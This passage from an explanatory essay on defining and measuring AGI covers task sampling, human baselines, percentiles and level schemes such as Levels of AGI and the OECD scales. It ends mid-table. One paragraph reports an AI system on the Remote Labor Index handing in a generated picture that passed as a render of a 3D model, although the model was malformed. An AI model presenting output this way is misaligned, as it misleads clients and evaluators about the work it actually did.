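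Only DeepMind's list treats metacognition and attention as separate faculties. Its metacognition category includes knowing one's limits, judging how likely an answer is to be right, and noticing mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues test a small part of this under memory retrieval, where one sample question is about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, which never happened. A system could answer that question correctly and still be unable to tell which long tasks it can't do. Attention, in DeepMind's list, includes both ignoring distractions and noticing an unexpected change. The CHC-based list includes attention only as part of other abilities, such as finding a path through a maze.

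The two lists also differ in smaller ways. Both include theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want, but Burnell and colleagues group it with cooperation, negotiation and persuasion, for which the CHC-based list has no separate tests. Hendrycks and colleagues give marks for generating images and short videos, while Burnell and colleagues describe direct image generation as something humans can't do and leave it out of their generation faculty.

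Both groups admit to gaps. The sample questions in *A Definition of AGI* are in English and assume particular cultural knowledge, and those that test knowledge cover only some subjects. DeepMind's list doesn't describe touch, smell or temperature sensing in detail, though Burnell and colleagues note that these could help a system that cooks or works in a factory. A separate problem of validity is whether categories drawn from human psychology suit AI at all.

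### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "most economically valuable work", which suggests drawing test tasks from the economy instead of from a set of mental abilities. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, takes this approach. It starts with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), then selects the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector.

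GDPval counts an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks are digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The task lists came from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and GPT-4o labeled each task as digital or not. The benchmark itself has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations, and 220 of them are public. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the benchmark tasks from their own work, and a typical one would take an expert about seven hours.

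Other professionals then compared the results without being told which came from a person. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons on the public tasks. That figure is too old to show how well the models of late 2026 would do.

Patwardhan and colleagues say they left out manual work and tasks that need extensive unwritten know-how, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people. Their sampling rule also excludes small sectors, occupations with a low total wage bill and all unpaid work, such as caring for a relative. The 44 occupations they chose are about 5% of the 831 for which they had wage data, although people in those 44 earn about $3 trillion a year. Even a perfect score would not establish that a system outperforms humans at *most* economically valuable work.

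*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, sampled a different part of the economy. The researchers started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They removed categories that require physical labour, take a long time to evaluate (such as improving a website's search ranking), or can't easily be checked in a web browser. This left 43 categories. They advertised for freelancers in each category, bought samples of their past work, and added some projects from elsewhere. After further checks, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours.

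GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both appeared in October 2025, with very different results. Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat experts in almost half of the comparisons on GDPval, while the best system on the Remote Labor Index, Manus, completed only 2.5% of projects to a standard a reasonable client would accept. Different scoring rules explain some of the gap, but the benchmarks also sample different tasks. Mazeika and colleagues argue that GDPval concentrates on tasks many professions share, such as writing and web search, whereas freelancers do much more design, audio and video work. GDPval also gives the system the full context of each task, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance fell when they provided less context. Someone who saw only one of these benchmarks could have reached a very different conclusion about how close AI was to professional standard at paid work than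 someone who saw only the other.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in the July 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By 10 November 2026, its successor Claude Fable 5.2 led the ranking with 41.3%, and GPT-6 Astra had 20.8%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Part of the rise may come from better test conditions. The early runs had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, while the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 $150 and added a second AI agent to criticise the work before submission.

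The 41.3% also covers a narrower range of work than the benchmark's name suggests. The benchmark leaves out projects that involve working in a team or talking to a client, such as tutoring, and Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a perfect score might still do worse than people at them. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

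Hendrycks and colleagues have a more basic objection to using paid work to define AGI. A narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent, so economic value doesn't imply general ability. The economy also combines the skills of millions of specialists. An architect can't usually compose music for a video game, and very few people could complete even half of the Remote Labor Index alone, but we don't conclude that most people lack general intelligence. Work samples are therefore a good way to test OpenAI's definition or predict effects on jobs, but they set the wrong standard for a definition based on one educated adult.

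### Every computable environment

Legg and Hutter avoided choosing between kinds of human activity by including every environment that a computer program could produce, provided its total reward never exceeds 1. Their formula, Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), scores an agent π by adding up its expected reward V in every such environment μ, with less weight for complex environments. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit program gives a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program about one in a million.

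Nobody can calculate this sum exactly. It has infinitely many terms, but the bigger obstacle is calculating K. A researcher can put an upper limit on K by finding a short program that produces the environment, but can't in general rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that never stop. K also depends on the reference computer, since an environment that takes few bits to describe in one programming language may take many in another. This dependence matters because the simplest environments get most of the weight in the sum.

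José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe (2010), in *Measuring Universal Intelligence*, turned the idea into something an evaluator could run, which they called an anytime intelligence test. They made four main changes:

1. They replaced K with a measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. This measure can be computed, and it keeps out environments that would take too long to run.
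2. They kept only environments where the agent's actions continue to make a difference. In many randomly generated worlds, nothing the agent does affects its reward, or one early mistake ruins everything after it, so these worlds reveal little about ability.
3. They balanced the rewards so that an agent acting at random expects to score zero.
4. They made the test adaptive. It begins with simple environments and short time limits, moves to more complex environments when the agent does well and to simpler ones when it does badly, and allows more time as it goes on.

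The evaluator can stop at any moment and have an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. In principle, the same procedure works for slow and fast agents, including rats, people and computers.

In an early trial, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Humans and AI Agents*, gave a simplified version of the test to human volunteers and to Q-learning, a basic algorithm that records which actions have led to reward. The two did about equally well, although people can do vastly more than Q-learning outside the test. The trial used only a few small environments, so it doesn't refute the whole approach. But sampling from all environments removes human bias by giving very little weight to the environments people care about. Randomly generated worlds contain no language or customs and rarely any other minds, so much of what people know is useless in them.

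### A few emblematic tasks

Tests like the coffee test go to the other extreme and use one memorable task to stand for all the rest. If every AGI could do the task, then a system that repeatedly fails it under fair conditions isn't an AGI, but a system that succeeds isn't necessarily one.

A pass can still be evidence, and probability theory gives a way to say how much:

odds of AGI after a pass = odds before × P(pass | AGI) ÷ P(pass | not AGI)

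A pass multiplies the odds that a system is an AGI by P(pass | AGI) / P(pass | not AGI), the chance that an AGI would pass divided by the chance that a non-AGI would. Suppose an AGI would make the coffee 95% of the time. If other machines would succeed only 1% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 95. But if a company has built a robot specially for making coffee in strangers' kitchens, and it succeeds 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by less than 1.06. So a single test is most informative before anyone has heard of it, and becomes less informative as developers start working towards it.

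A system can also appear to pass without doing the work the task was meant to require. In one Remote Labor Index project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture, but the Center for AI Safety found that the picture came from an image generator and that the 3D model it was supposedly rendered from was malformed. A judge who looked only at the picture would have credited the system with an architectural skill it had not used.

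A longer list of tasks helps, because a developer has to prepare for all of them, but passing every task still wouldn't prove general ability. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for having the ability it tests. Burnell and colleagues similarly argue that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence, while a system with strong results in all ten would need further scrutiny. Emblematic tasks are therefore useful as a check after a broader test. If a system scores well across many domains but can't make coffee, book a trip or run a meeting, the broader test has probably missed something.

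### The dispute over physical tasks

Failing the coffee test rules out AGI only if the definition of AGI includes physical skill, and many frameworks leave it out. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors". A robot that drops a cup may understand the task but have a poor gripper. Similarly, someone who is paralysed hasn't lost their general intelligence.

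On the other hand, controlling a body is partly a mental skill. A waiter carrying a full tray through a crowd has to predict how people will move and adjust constantly. Burnell and colleagues list motor control under the faculty of generation, although a system without a body could still do well on that faculty through text and speech. Also, if AGI means replacing human labour, as OpenAI's charter suggests, a test that leaves out the work of builders, nurses and cooks misses a large part of what the term is supposed to cover. Hendrycks and colleagues address this with a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones.

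Testing understanding separately from movement removes some of the disagreement. *A Definition of AGI* already includes questions on how to move a zip to close a suitcase and on whether events in a video are physically possible. An evaluator could go further and have a system direct a person who carries out its instructions for making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. If the person succeeds, the system has the necessary knowledge and planning ability, and if it later fails with a robot arm, the problem is more likely to be control or hardware. This would not settle whether AGI should include physical skill, but reporting both results would let readers apply either definition.

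### When are two tasks different?

All of these methods count or weigh tasks, so they rely on some idea of when two tasks differ. A test with a thousand items is not broad if the items are variations on one problem. *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016) argues that AI has no principled way to decide when tasks differ. The paper compares AI with aeronautics, where engineers can change the wind speed in a test and know which property they have varied. An AI evaluator who switches from chess to answering questions changes many things at once and can't tell how different the two tasks are.

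One proposal is to describe a task by its parts: the variables in the environment, how they change, which of them the system can observe or control, what counts as success, and how much time and energy the system has. Evaluators could then compare tasks, break them into subtasks and estimate what they demand. Two delivery jobs that differ only in street names would have almost the same description. But if the streets in one job also changed during the journey and the driver could see only one block ahead, the jobs would differ in important ways.

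The proposal is still only an outline, and it is easier to apply to moving a parcel than to writing a eulogy, where it is hard to list the variables or define success. But evaluators need a better measure of difficulty than the one they often use, the time a person needs, which is a poor guide to how hard a mixed set of tasks will be for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that AI systems were no less successful on projects that took people longer. The systems could finish some digital art or coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

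### Publishing the sampling rule and the gaps

Until someone develops such a theory, no evaluator can prove that a set of tasks represents general ability. Evaluators should therefore at least show readers how they chose the tasks. They should publish the full list the tasks came from, each filter they applied and how many categories remained after it, who chose the individual items, and what kinds of task are known to be missing.

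The Remote Labor Index comes close to this standard. Mazeika and colleagues report how many categories remained at each stage. The count fell from 64 to 43 and then to 23, so readers can tell that a score doesn't directly measure performance in the other 41. The team keeps 230 of the 240 projects private, so publishing the selection rule doesn't reveal the test.

The selection rule also determines which statistical claims a score can support. The 240 projects are not a random sample of all freelance work, because they depend on which freelancers answered the advertisements and which projects reviewers could check. For a random sample of that size, a result of 41.3% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points in either direction. That margin covers only chance variation in sampling, and a larger sample chosen in the same way would still miss tutoring and project management.

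When evaluators know which categories a test leaves out, they can draw a small number of new tasks from those categories and compare the results with the main score. If a system does much worse on the new tasks, the main score overstates the system's breadth, and those categories belong in the next version of the test.

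## Comparing a system with people

Even with a good set of tasks, an evaluator has to decide how well a system must do them. Most frameworks set the standard at "human level", but they differ in which humans they compare the system with.

### Which people set the standard

The ARC Prize Foundation recruited members of the public for *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) and had ten of them try each game-like environment in person. OpenAI's GDPval instead compares systems with experienced professionals. The table covers these two benchmarks and three frameworks.

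| Framework or benchmark | Reference population | What counts as matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Adults who have the skill in question | A percentile among those adults |
| *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | Doing the tasks that such adults can usually do |
| DeepMind's cognitive framework | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary education | A percentile in the sample, for each faculty |
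| ARC-AGI-3 | Ten members of the public per environment | Needing no more actions than a middling successful player |
| GDPval | Experienced professionals in each occupation | Work that other professionals rate as good or better |

The baseline in the ARC-AGI-3 row covers only "successful" players, so it sets a higher standard, relative to the public, on harder levels. The foundation ranks the people who finished a level by how few actions they took and uses the upper median as the baseline. If four of the ten finish, the baseline is the third-placed player, who did better than seven of the ten. If all ten finish, it is the sixth-placed player, who is about average.

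An invented example shows how much the choice of population can matter. A system scores 68 on a test. Adults in general average 50 on it, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10. Adults who have the relevant skill average 65, with a standard deviation of 8. To find the system's percentile, an evaluator works out how many standard deviations it is above or below each average:

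(68 − 50) ÷ 10 = 1.8 for adults in general

(68 − 65) ÷ 8 = 0.375 for skilled adults

If the scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), these figures correspond to about the 96th and 65th percentiles. The table adds a second system, which scores 60.

| Invented reference population | Percentile of a score of 68 | Percentile of a score of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in general | 96th | 84th |
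| Skilled adults | 65th | 27th |

The second system is well above the median adult but well below the median skilled adult, so an evaluator could truthfully report it as either above or below human level. The gap between these two comparisons is wider for rare skills. If only 5% of adults could program, a system that could program a little, but worse than all of them, would still be at the 95th percentile of adults.

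In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd argues for comparing systems with skilled people, because employers don't hire at random. This makes sense for a single job, but across many jobs the comparison group changes, from translators to accountants to tax lawyers. A system that matched the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks would therefore be more like a large company's staff than like any one person. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by using one educated adult as their standard, but they don't place systems on a measured distribution of such adults' scores.

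An evaluator who records each participant's training and experience doesn't have to choose a comparison group in advance. The evaluator can use the same results to calculate the system's percentile among all adults and among those with the skill, as long as enough skilled people take part.

### DeepMind's procedure, step by step

Burnell and colleagues give the fullest account of how to collect a human baseline for an AGI framework. Their procedure has four steps.

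1. **Choose the people.** They want a large, demographically representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. They aim to cover a wide range of human ability, but many real-world tasks need knowledge that people acquire through schooling and only fully develop as adults. They don't name a country, which matters because the share of adults who finished secondary school varies greatly around the world.
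2. **Give everyone the same instructions.** People and systems get the same wording, the same worked examples, if there are any, and the same format for answers.
3. **Give everyone the same tools.** If the evaluators expect the system to use a calculator or a search engine, the participants should have one too.
4. **Place the system on the human distribution.** The evaluators work out a score on each faculty for every person and for the system, then calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms.

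People and AI systems can't always be tested under equal conditions. Language models receive text directly as data, while people have to see it or feel it in braille. Burnell and colleagues regard receiving text as data as an easier kind of reading, and they suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

The third step also doesn't specify which tools people should be allowed to use. Morris and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a baseline of 424 online participants who could use the internet and AI tools, provided they didn't rely on AI alone. Such a baseline is useful for deciding whether AI can replace people who already work with AI, but less useful for measuring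 human ability, because the AI tools account for some of the score.

The last step requires the most resources because a percentile needs a score for each person, so every participant has to attempt enough tasks in a faculty to make their score meaningful. Burnell and colleagues say evaluators could simply combine the task results, but suggest that item response theory may work better. This statistical method estimates ability from which answers are right and how hard each question is. The system's own score also needs a margin of error, because its answers vary from run to run.

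### Why the 99th percentile needs so many people

According to Burnell and colleagues, a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties can match almost anyone in the sample. But a sample of a few hundred people is too small to estimate the 99th percentile of the wider population accurately. A random sample of 300 adults would include, on average, only three people from the top 1% in a given faculty, and there is about a 5% chance that it would include none.

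Suppose a system outperforms 297 of the 300 adults in a sample. Its percentile in the sample is 99, but the 95% confidence interval for its percentile in the population runs from about 97.1 to 99.8. At the lower end, one adult in 35 would do better than the system, and at the upper end only about one in 480 would.

The same problem arises if the evaluator uses the 99th percentile as a pass mark. On the invented test with a standard deviation of 10, a sample of 300 people would give the median to within about 1.4 points either way, but the 99th percentile only to within about 4.2. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores would give a narrower margin, but this relies on the highest scores following the curve too. Only about three of the 300 people would score above the 99th percentile, which is too few to confirm that.

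Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to beat the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of people tested. On the invented test, where adults average 50, the best of 100 people would score about 75 on average and the best of 1,000 about 82. An evaluator could therefore make the standard easier by recruiting fewer people.

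A sample would need about 3,000 people to include 30 from the top 1%. It is cheaper to give a large group a short screening test, invite a higher proportion of the strong performers to take the full test, and then weight the results to correct for this. Both methods depend on ability not affecting whether the people invited take part. If the best surgeons and physicists are too busy to take the test, a larger sample still won't include them.

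### How good published baselines are

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined claims that AI had surpassed people at understanding language. One benchmark it studied was SuperGLUE, a set of ten English-language tasks. The best systems had beaten the human baseline on six of them. The paper found that people and systems had mostly answered different sets of questions. On six of the ten tasks, people answered only 100 questions per task, while systems answered the full test.

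In BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task with yes-or-no questions about short passages, people answered only 100 questions, about 3% of the test. They scored 89.0%, and the best of five leading systems scored 92.4%. With so few questions, the human score has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the difference could be due to which questions people happened to get.

On most SuperGLUE tasks, the researchers calculated the human baseline from the majority answer of several people. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority answer is right 94% of the time. On the six tasks with 100 questions, the researchers also admitted only workers who scored at or above the median in a training round. Both choices raise the baseline above what a typical worker could achieve.

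Other flaws probably lowered the human baseline. Workers on one reading task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, and Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay contributed to poor results. They also found mistakes in the official answers. A system trained on similar questions can learn patterns that lead to the expected answer even when the evidence for it is unclear, but a person seeing the questions for the first time can't. Because some flaws raise the baseline and others lower it, adding or subtracting a few points can't correct it.

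The systems in that study are long out of date, but some of the same problems appear in newer benchmarks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found small samples or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and missing margins of error.

*RAIL* (2026), a benchmark for AI that listens to audio, avoids one of these faults by comparing people and models on the same 640 questions. But only 24 people took part, and each question got between two and five human answers. People averaged 64.0% on auditory processing, with results on its seven parts ranging from 45.2% to 88.5%. These averages give a rough idea of which tasks people find hard, but they can't be used to place a model within the range of human ability, because there were so few participants and they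 answered different selections of questions.

*CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through psychology experiments, takes most of its human baselines from earlier studies. Of the 31 numerical baselines, 24 come from the original participants' data and three from published statistics, and the developers set the other four. None comes from people doing CogArena's own version of the tasks. The developers acknowledge that their visual recognition images are probably easier than the photographs in the original study. People would therefore likely score higher on CogArena's images than the baseline suggests, so the comparison probably makes AI agents look better than they should. The developers plan to collect new human data for all ten tasks.

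Paying people well and rewarding correct answers helps motivate them. For *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), 407 people worked in a conference room for $115 to $150 per 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. Payment doesn't make the sample representative, though, since only people who could come to the venue could take part.

#### Adjusting to the world population

Romero and colleagues propose correcting narrow samples statistically instead of replacing them. Their reference population is everyone alive. They rate the difficulty of a question by the share of the world's people, p, who would answer it correctly:

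difficulty = −log₁₀(p)

A question that one person in ten can answer has difficulty 1, and one that one in a thousand can answer has difficulty 3, on a logarithmic scale whose base is later adjusted for different abilities. Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so language models estimate p, the proportion of people who can answer, from the results of a smaller group, taking into account age, education, language and other differences.

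They tested the method on existing datasets by having models predict a whole group's results from those of a subgroup. On a set of reasoning questions, the predictions were off by three to four percentage points on average, compared with about seven when assuming that everyone did as well as the subgroup. On TIMSS, an international test of schoolchildren, the average error was 12 to 16 points, and the predictions correlated less strongly with the true results (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the unadjusted subgroup results did (about 0.83). The method therefore seems to work on uniform puzzles, but it can make estimates worse where schooling and culture vary, which is where adjustment matters most for a scale based on the world population. Extrapolating from a dataset to all of humanity remains untested.

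For now, a clear description of a narrow sample of people is more useful than an uncertain estimate for a broad one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had and what resources they could use. Developers must also report any differences between the human and AI tests. AGI evaluators could adopt the same list and add anonymised results for each person, so others could recalculate the percentiles for a different group.

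### Is the human yardstick arbitrary?

Some researchers object to using people as the standard. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls definitions based on human-level performance intuitive but "anthropocentric and hard to quantify". He builds on the AI researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, which doesn't refer to people. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that under this definition a system has finite memory and time and must respond in real time to an open environment.

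Bennett compares systems directly, calling system A more adaptable than system B if A can complete every task that B can, and some others as well. This rule can't rank two systems when each can do something the other can't, as is the case with current AI and people. He still defines AGI by comparison with people, as an artificial scientist that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist and can plan and carry out useful experiments. This is a more demanding standard than matching the average adult.

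A human standard could also miss forms of intelligence unlike our own. Ben Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) discusses a definition by Weaver that could suit such systems. It emphasises a system's ability to preserve itself as a distinct individual and to transform itself into something beyond what it is now. A percentile on a memory test would show little about either ability. AI also already has some abilities that people lack, as Burnell and colleagues accept, so no human distribution exists for them. One example is perceiving its surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

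Universal psychometrics, a research programme associated with José Hernández-Orallo, aims to measure people, animals and machines with the same tests. McPherson shares the concern behind it and argues that tests made of typical human tasks are biased towards human-like intelligence. The anytime intelligence test was an attempt at a more neutral measure. In its early trial, people did no better than Q-learning, which looked wrong only because everyone already knew what people can do. Although the test was meant to work without a comparison with people, the researchers still needed one to judge it.

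Hernández-Orallo also co-wrote Romero and colleagues' paper, which keeps people as the reference. Romero and colleagues compare this to defining a unit of length by the average human foot and then using it to measure other objects. By this analogy, the choice of unit is separate from the choice of tasks, so an evaluator could include tasks that have no place in ordinary human life and still report what share of people can do them. The unit fails only when nobody can do the task, because the share is then zero and −log₁₀(0) is infinite.

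One argument for using people as the standard is that they are, as Hendrycks and colleagues put it, "the only existing example of general intelligence". This argument is weak on its own because, with only one example, researchers can't tell which features of the human mind are necessary for general intelligence and which are accidents of evolution, such as our small working memory.

A better argument for comparing AI with people is that it helps predict how AI will affect them. Romero and colleagues say human comparisons are needed to judge when AI can automate people's work and to inform policymakers about risks. Todd argues that an AI with a narrower range of abilities than people would remain a tool that makes workers more productive, while one that could do almost everything people do would be more like an addition to the workforce. The human level is an obvious threshold to use when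 predicting that change, even if we learn little from it about intelligence in general.

Another difficulty, raised by a reader of Todd's essay, is that human ability depends heavily on time and tools. An expert can do much more mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and even more with mathematical software. This makes "human level at mathematics" too vague to test. An evaluator could instead test whether a system does better than half of mathematics graduates who have two hours and a calculator.

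## Dividing progress into levels

A percentile shows where a system falls in the human range on one task or faculty. To describe overall progress, most frameworks divide that range, or something like it, into levels. Levels show differences between systems that would all fall below a single threshold, such as a chatbot that writes passable essays and one that could do most of an accountant's job.

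A level scheme needs a variable that increases from one level to the next, thresholds that separate the levels, and a rule for systems that pass a threshold in some respects but not in others. Swimming badges, for example, might be awarded by distance, with thresholds at 25 and 50 metres, but the organisers still need a rule for a child who can swim 50 metres on her front and only ten on her back. AI systems' abilities are much more uneven than swimmers', but most AGI frameworks leave this rule vague.

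The level numbers also give only an order, so going from level 1 to level 2 may take much less progress than going from 2 to 3. Morris and colleagues expect the pace to vary, and suggest that a system might reach its next level especially fast after gaining the ability to learn new skills.

### The Levels of AGI matrix

Levels of AGI classifies AI systems by both performance and generality. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples in the table are Morris and colleagues' approximate ratings from 2023.

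| Performance | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, IBM's Watson | None in 2023 |
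| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None in 2023 |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None in 2023; this would be artificial superintelligence |

A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks, so it may do better on some. In 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so they rated the models Emerging (level 1) overall. They recommend that developers include a model's full mix of levels in its documentation, because the overall level doesn't show these differences.

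The top level is the hardest to confirm. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* criticises "outperforms 100% of humans" as abstract and difficult to measure. In chess, an evaluator can test a program against the world champion, but most skills have no champion. If a system beats all 3,000 people in a random sample of skilled adults, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one skilled adult in 1,000 would beat it.

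### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate six-level scale, which describes how a person and an AI divide the work. They also predict which performance level is likely to make each arrangement practical and what new risks that arrangement would bring.

| Autonomy | Division of work | Example | Likely to need | Example of a new risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
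| 0: No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | No AI | None |
| 1: Tool | The person is in control and automates routine parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI | People lose skills |
| 2: Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | People trust it too much |
| 3: Collaborator | The two work as equals | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | People form one-sided attachments to it |
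| 4: Expert | The AI leads and the person gives guidance | Scientific discovery | Expert AGI | Mass job losses |
| 5: Agent | The AI works alone | A fully autonomous personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | The AI pursues the wrong goals |

Both scales have a level called "Expert". On the performance scale it is level 3 and means performance at the 90th percentile, while on the autonomy scale it is level 4 and means that the AI leads the work.

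The "likely to need" column is a prediction of when an arrangement will work well, but people can try it earlier. Morris and colleagues expect narrow systems to need a higher performance level than general ones for the same autonomy, because a general system is often much better at some tasks than its overall level suggests. They also think autonomy levels 3 to 5 may work only if the system has good metacognition and social skills, such as knowing when to consult a person.

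People may still choose less autonomy than a system could handle, just as a driving school may want an ordinary car rather than a self-driving one. DeepMind rates autonomy on a separate scale from performance. Axios overlooked that scale when it wrote in 2024 that neither OpenAI's nor DeepMind's levels mention AI acting without human direction, though this is true of DeepMind's performance levels.

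### What other schemes grade

OpenAI's five levels mostly describe kinds of activity. Axios gives the fullest list: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Quartz adds that a reasoner can do basic problem solving as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools, and that an agent can spend several days acting on a user's behalf. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward ‘Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024) reports that the company presented the levels to employees at a staff meeting and planned to share them with investors. OpenAI's leaders told staff in July 2024 that their systems were at level 1 and close to level 2.

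Goldman's headline asked where AGI was on this scale, but none of the five levels has that name. The order of the levels is also open to question. A courier can work unsupervised for days without solving doctorate-level problems, and a removals firm can run well even if nobody there has invented anything. An AI might therefore do the work of some organisations (level 5) before it could help with inventions (level 4).

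On each of the OECD's nine scales, level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between are qualitatively different steps that get harder for AI. For example, a robot might progress from handling objects in a tidy, controlled space to working among moving clutter.

According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, AI in November 2024 was at level 3 in language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. It was at level 2 in social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; handling objects; and robotic intelligence. These ratings are now nearly two years old.

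They also describe the best AI of any kind for each ability, rather than one system. In creativity, for example, the level 3 system was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, while language models were typically at level 2. The OECD suggests level 5 on all the scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence, but nine separate systems could each reach level 5 on a different scale without any of them being general. An evaluator using this benchmark for AGI should therefore require all nine ratings to come from the same system.

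*How Far Are We From AGI*, by Feng and colleagues, defines three levels that each combine many variables. A table lists 17 traits. Level 1 (Embryonic) has three of them, level 2 (Superhuman) has ten and level 3 (Ultimate) has all 17. The traits include performance, energy efficiency, empathy and following a user's preferences. A system that outperformed people at every job but wasted electricity would therefore not have all ten level 2 traits. The paper is also inconsistent about which level some traits belong to. According to the text, level 2 systems might show creativity, but the table lists creativity only at level 3.

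The same difficulty appears on a smaller scale in engineering. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (Neema, Jha and colleagues, 2025) proposes six levels based on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that teachers use: remember, understand, apply, analyse, create and reflect. Each level also specifies whether the AI evaluates an existing design or produces a new one, whether it deals with moving as well as static behaviour, and how open-ended the problem is. An AI might be able to design a bridge from a list of requirements but not analyse how the bridge will vibrate. Its design skill suggests at least level 4, but it lacks the analysis of moving behaviour that level 3 requires.

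| Scheme | What it grades | Level 3 | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI: performance | Results compared with skilled adults | At least the 90th percentile | 5: better than everyone |
| Levels of AGI: autonomy | Division of work between person and AI | Equal partners | 5: the AI works alone |
| OpenAI's five levels | Kind of activity, with more autonomy from level 3 | Takes actions for a user | 5: does the work of an organisation |
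| OECD indicators | Difficulty for AI, separately for nine abilities | Depends on the scale; in vision, copes with some changes in lighting and appearance | 5: every aspect of the human ability |
| *How Far Are We From AGI* | Performance, autonomy and other traits together | Improves itself without human help | 3 |
| Neema and colleagues | Kind of thinking and difficulty of the engineering problem | Applies knowledge to static and moving designs | 6: reflects on open-ended problems |

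Levels in one scheme can't be converted into levels in another, because a system can move up one scheme without moving up the other. AlphaZero is at level 5 for performance as a narrow system in Levels of AGI, and at level 3 for creativity on the OECD's scale. Feng and colleagues cite playing Go as one of the few specialised areas where AI has reached their level 2. AlphaZero doesn't reach even level 1 on OpenAI's scale, because it can't hold a conversation. "Level 3 AI" therefore has no definite meaning unless the speaker names the scheme.

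### How many tasks must reach a level

Even within one scheme, a system's level can depend on how the scheme treats uneven abilities. In this invented example, an evaluator tests a system on ten kinds of task, such as writing and arithmetic. Its percentiles among skilled adults are 99, 99, 95, 92, 90, 70, 60, 55, 30 and 5.

| Level | Threshold | Families that reach it |
|---|---|---|
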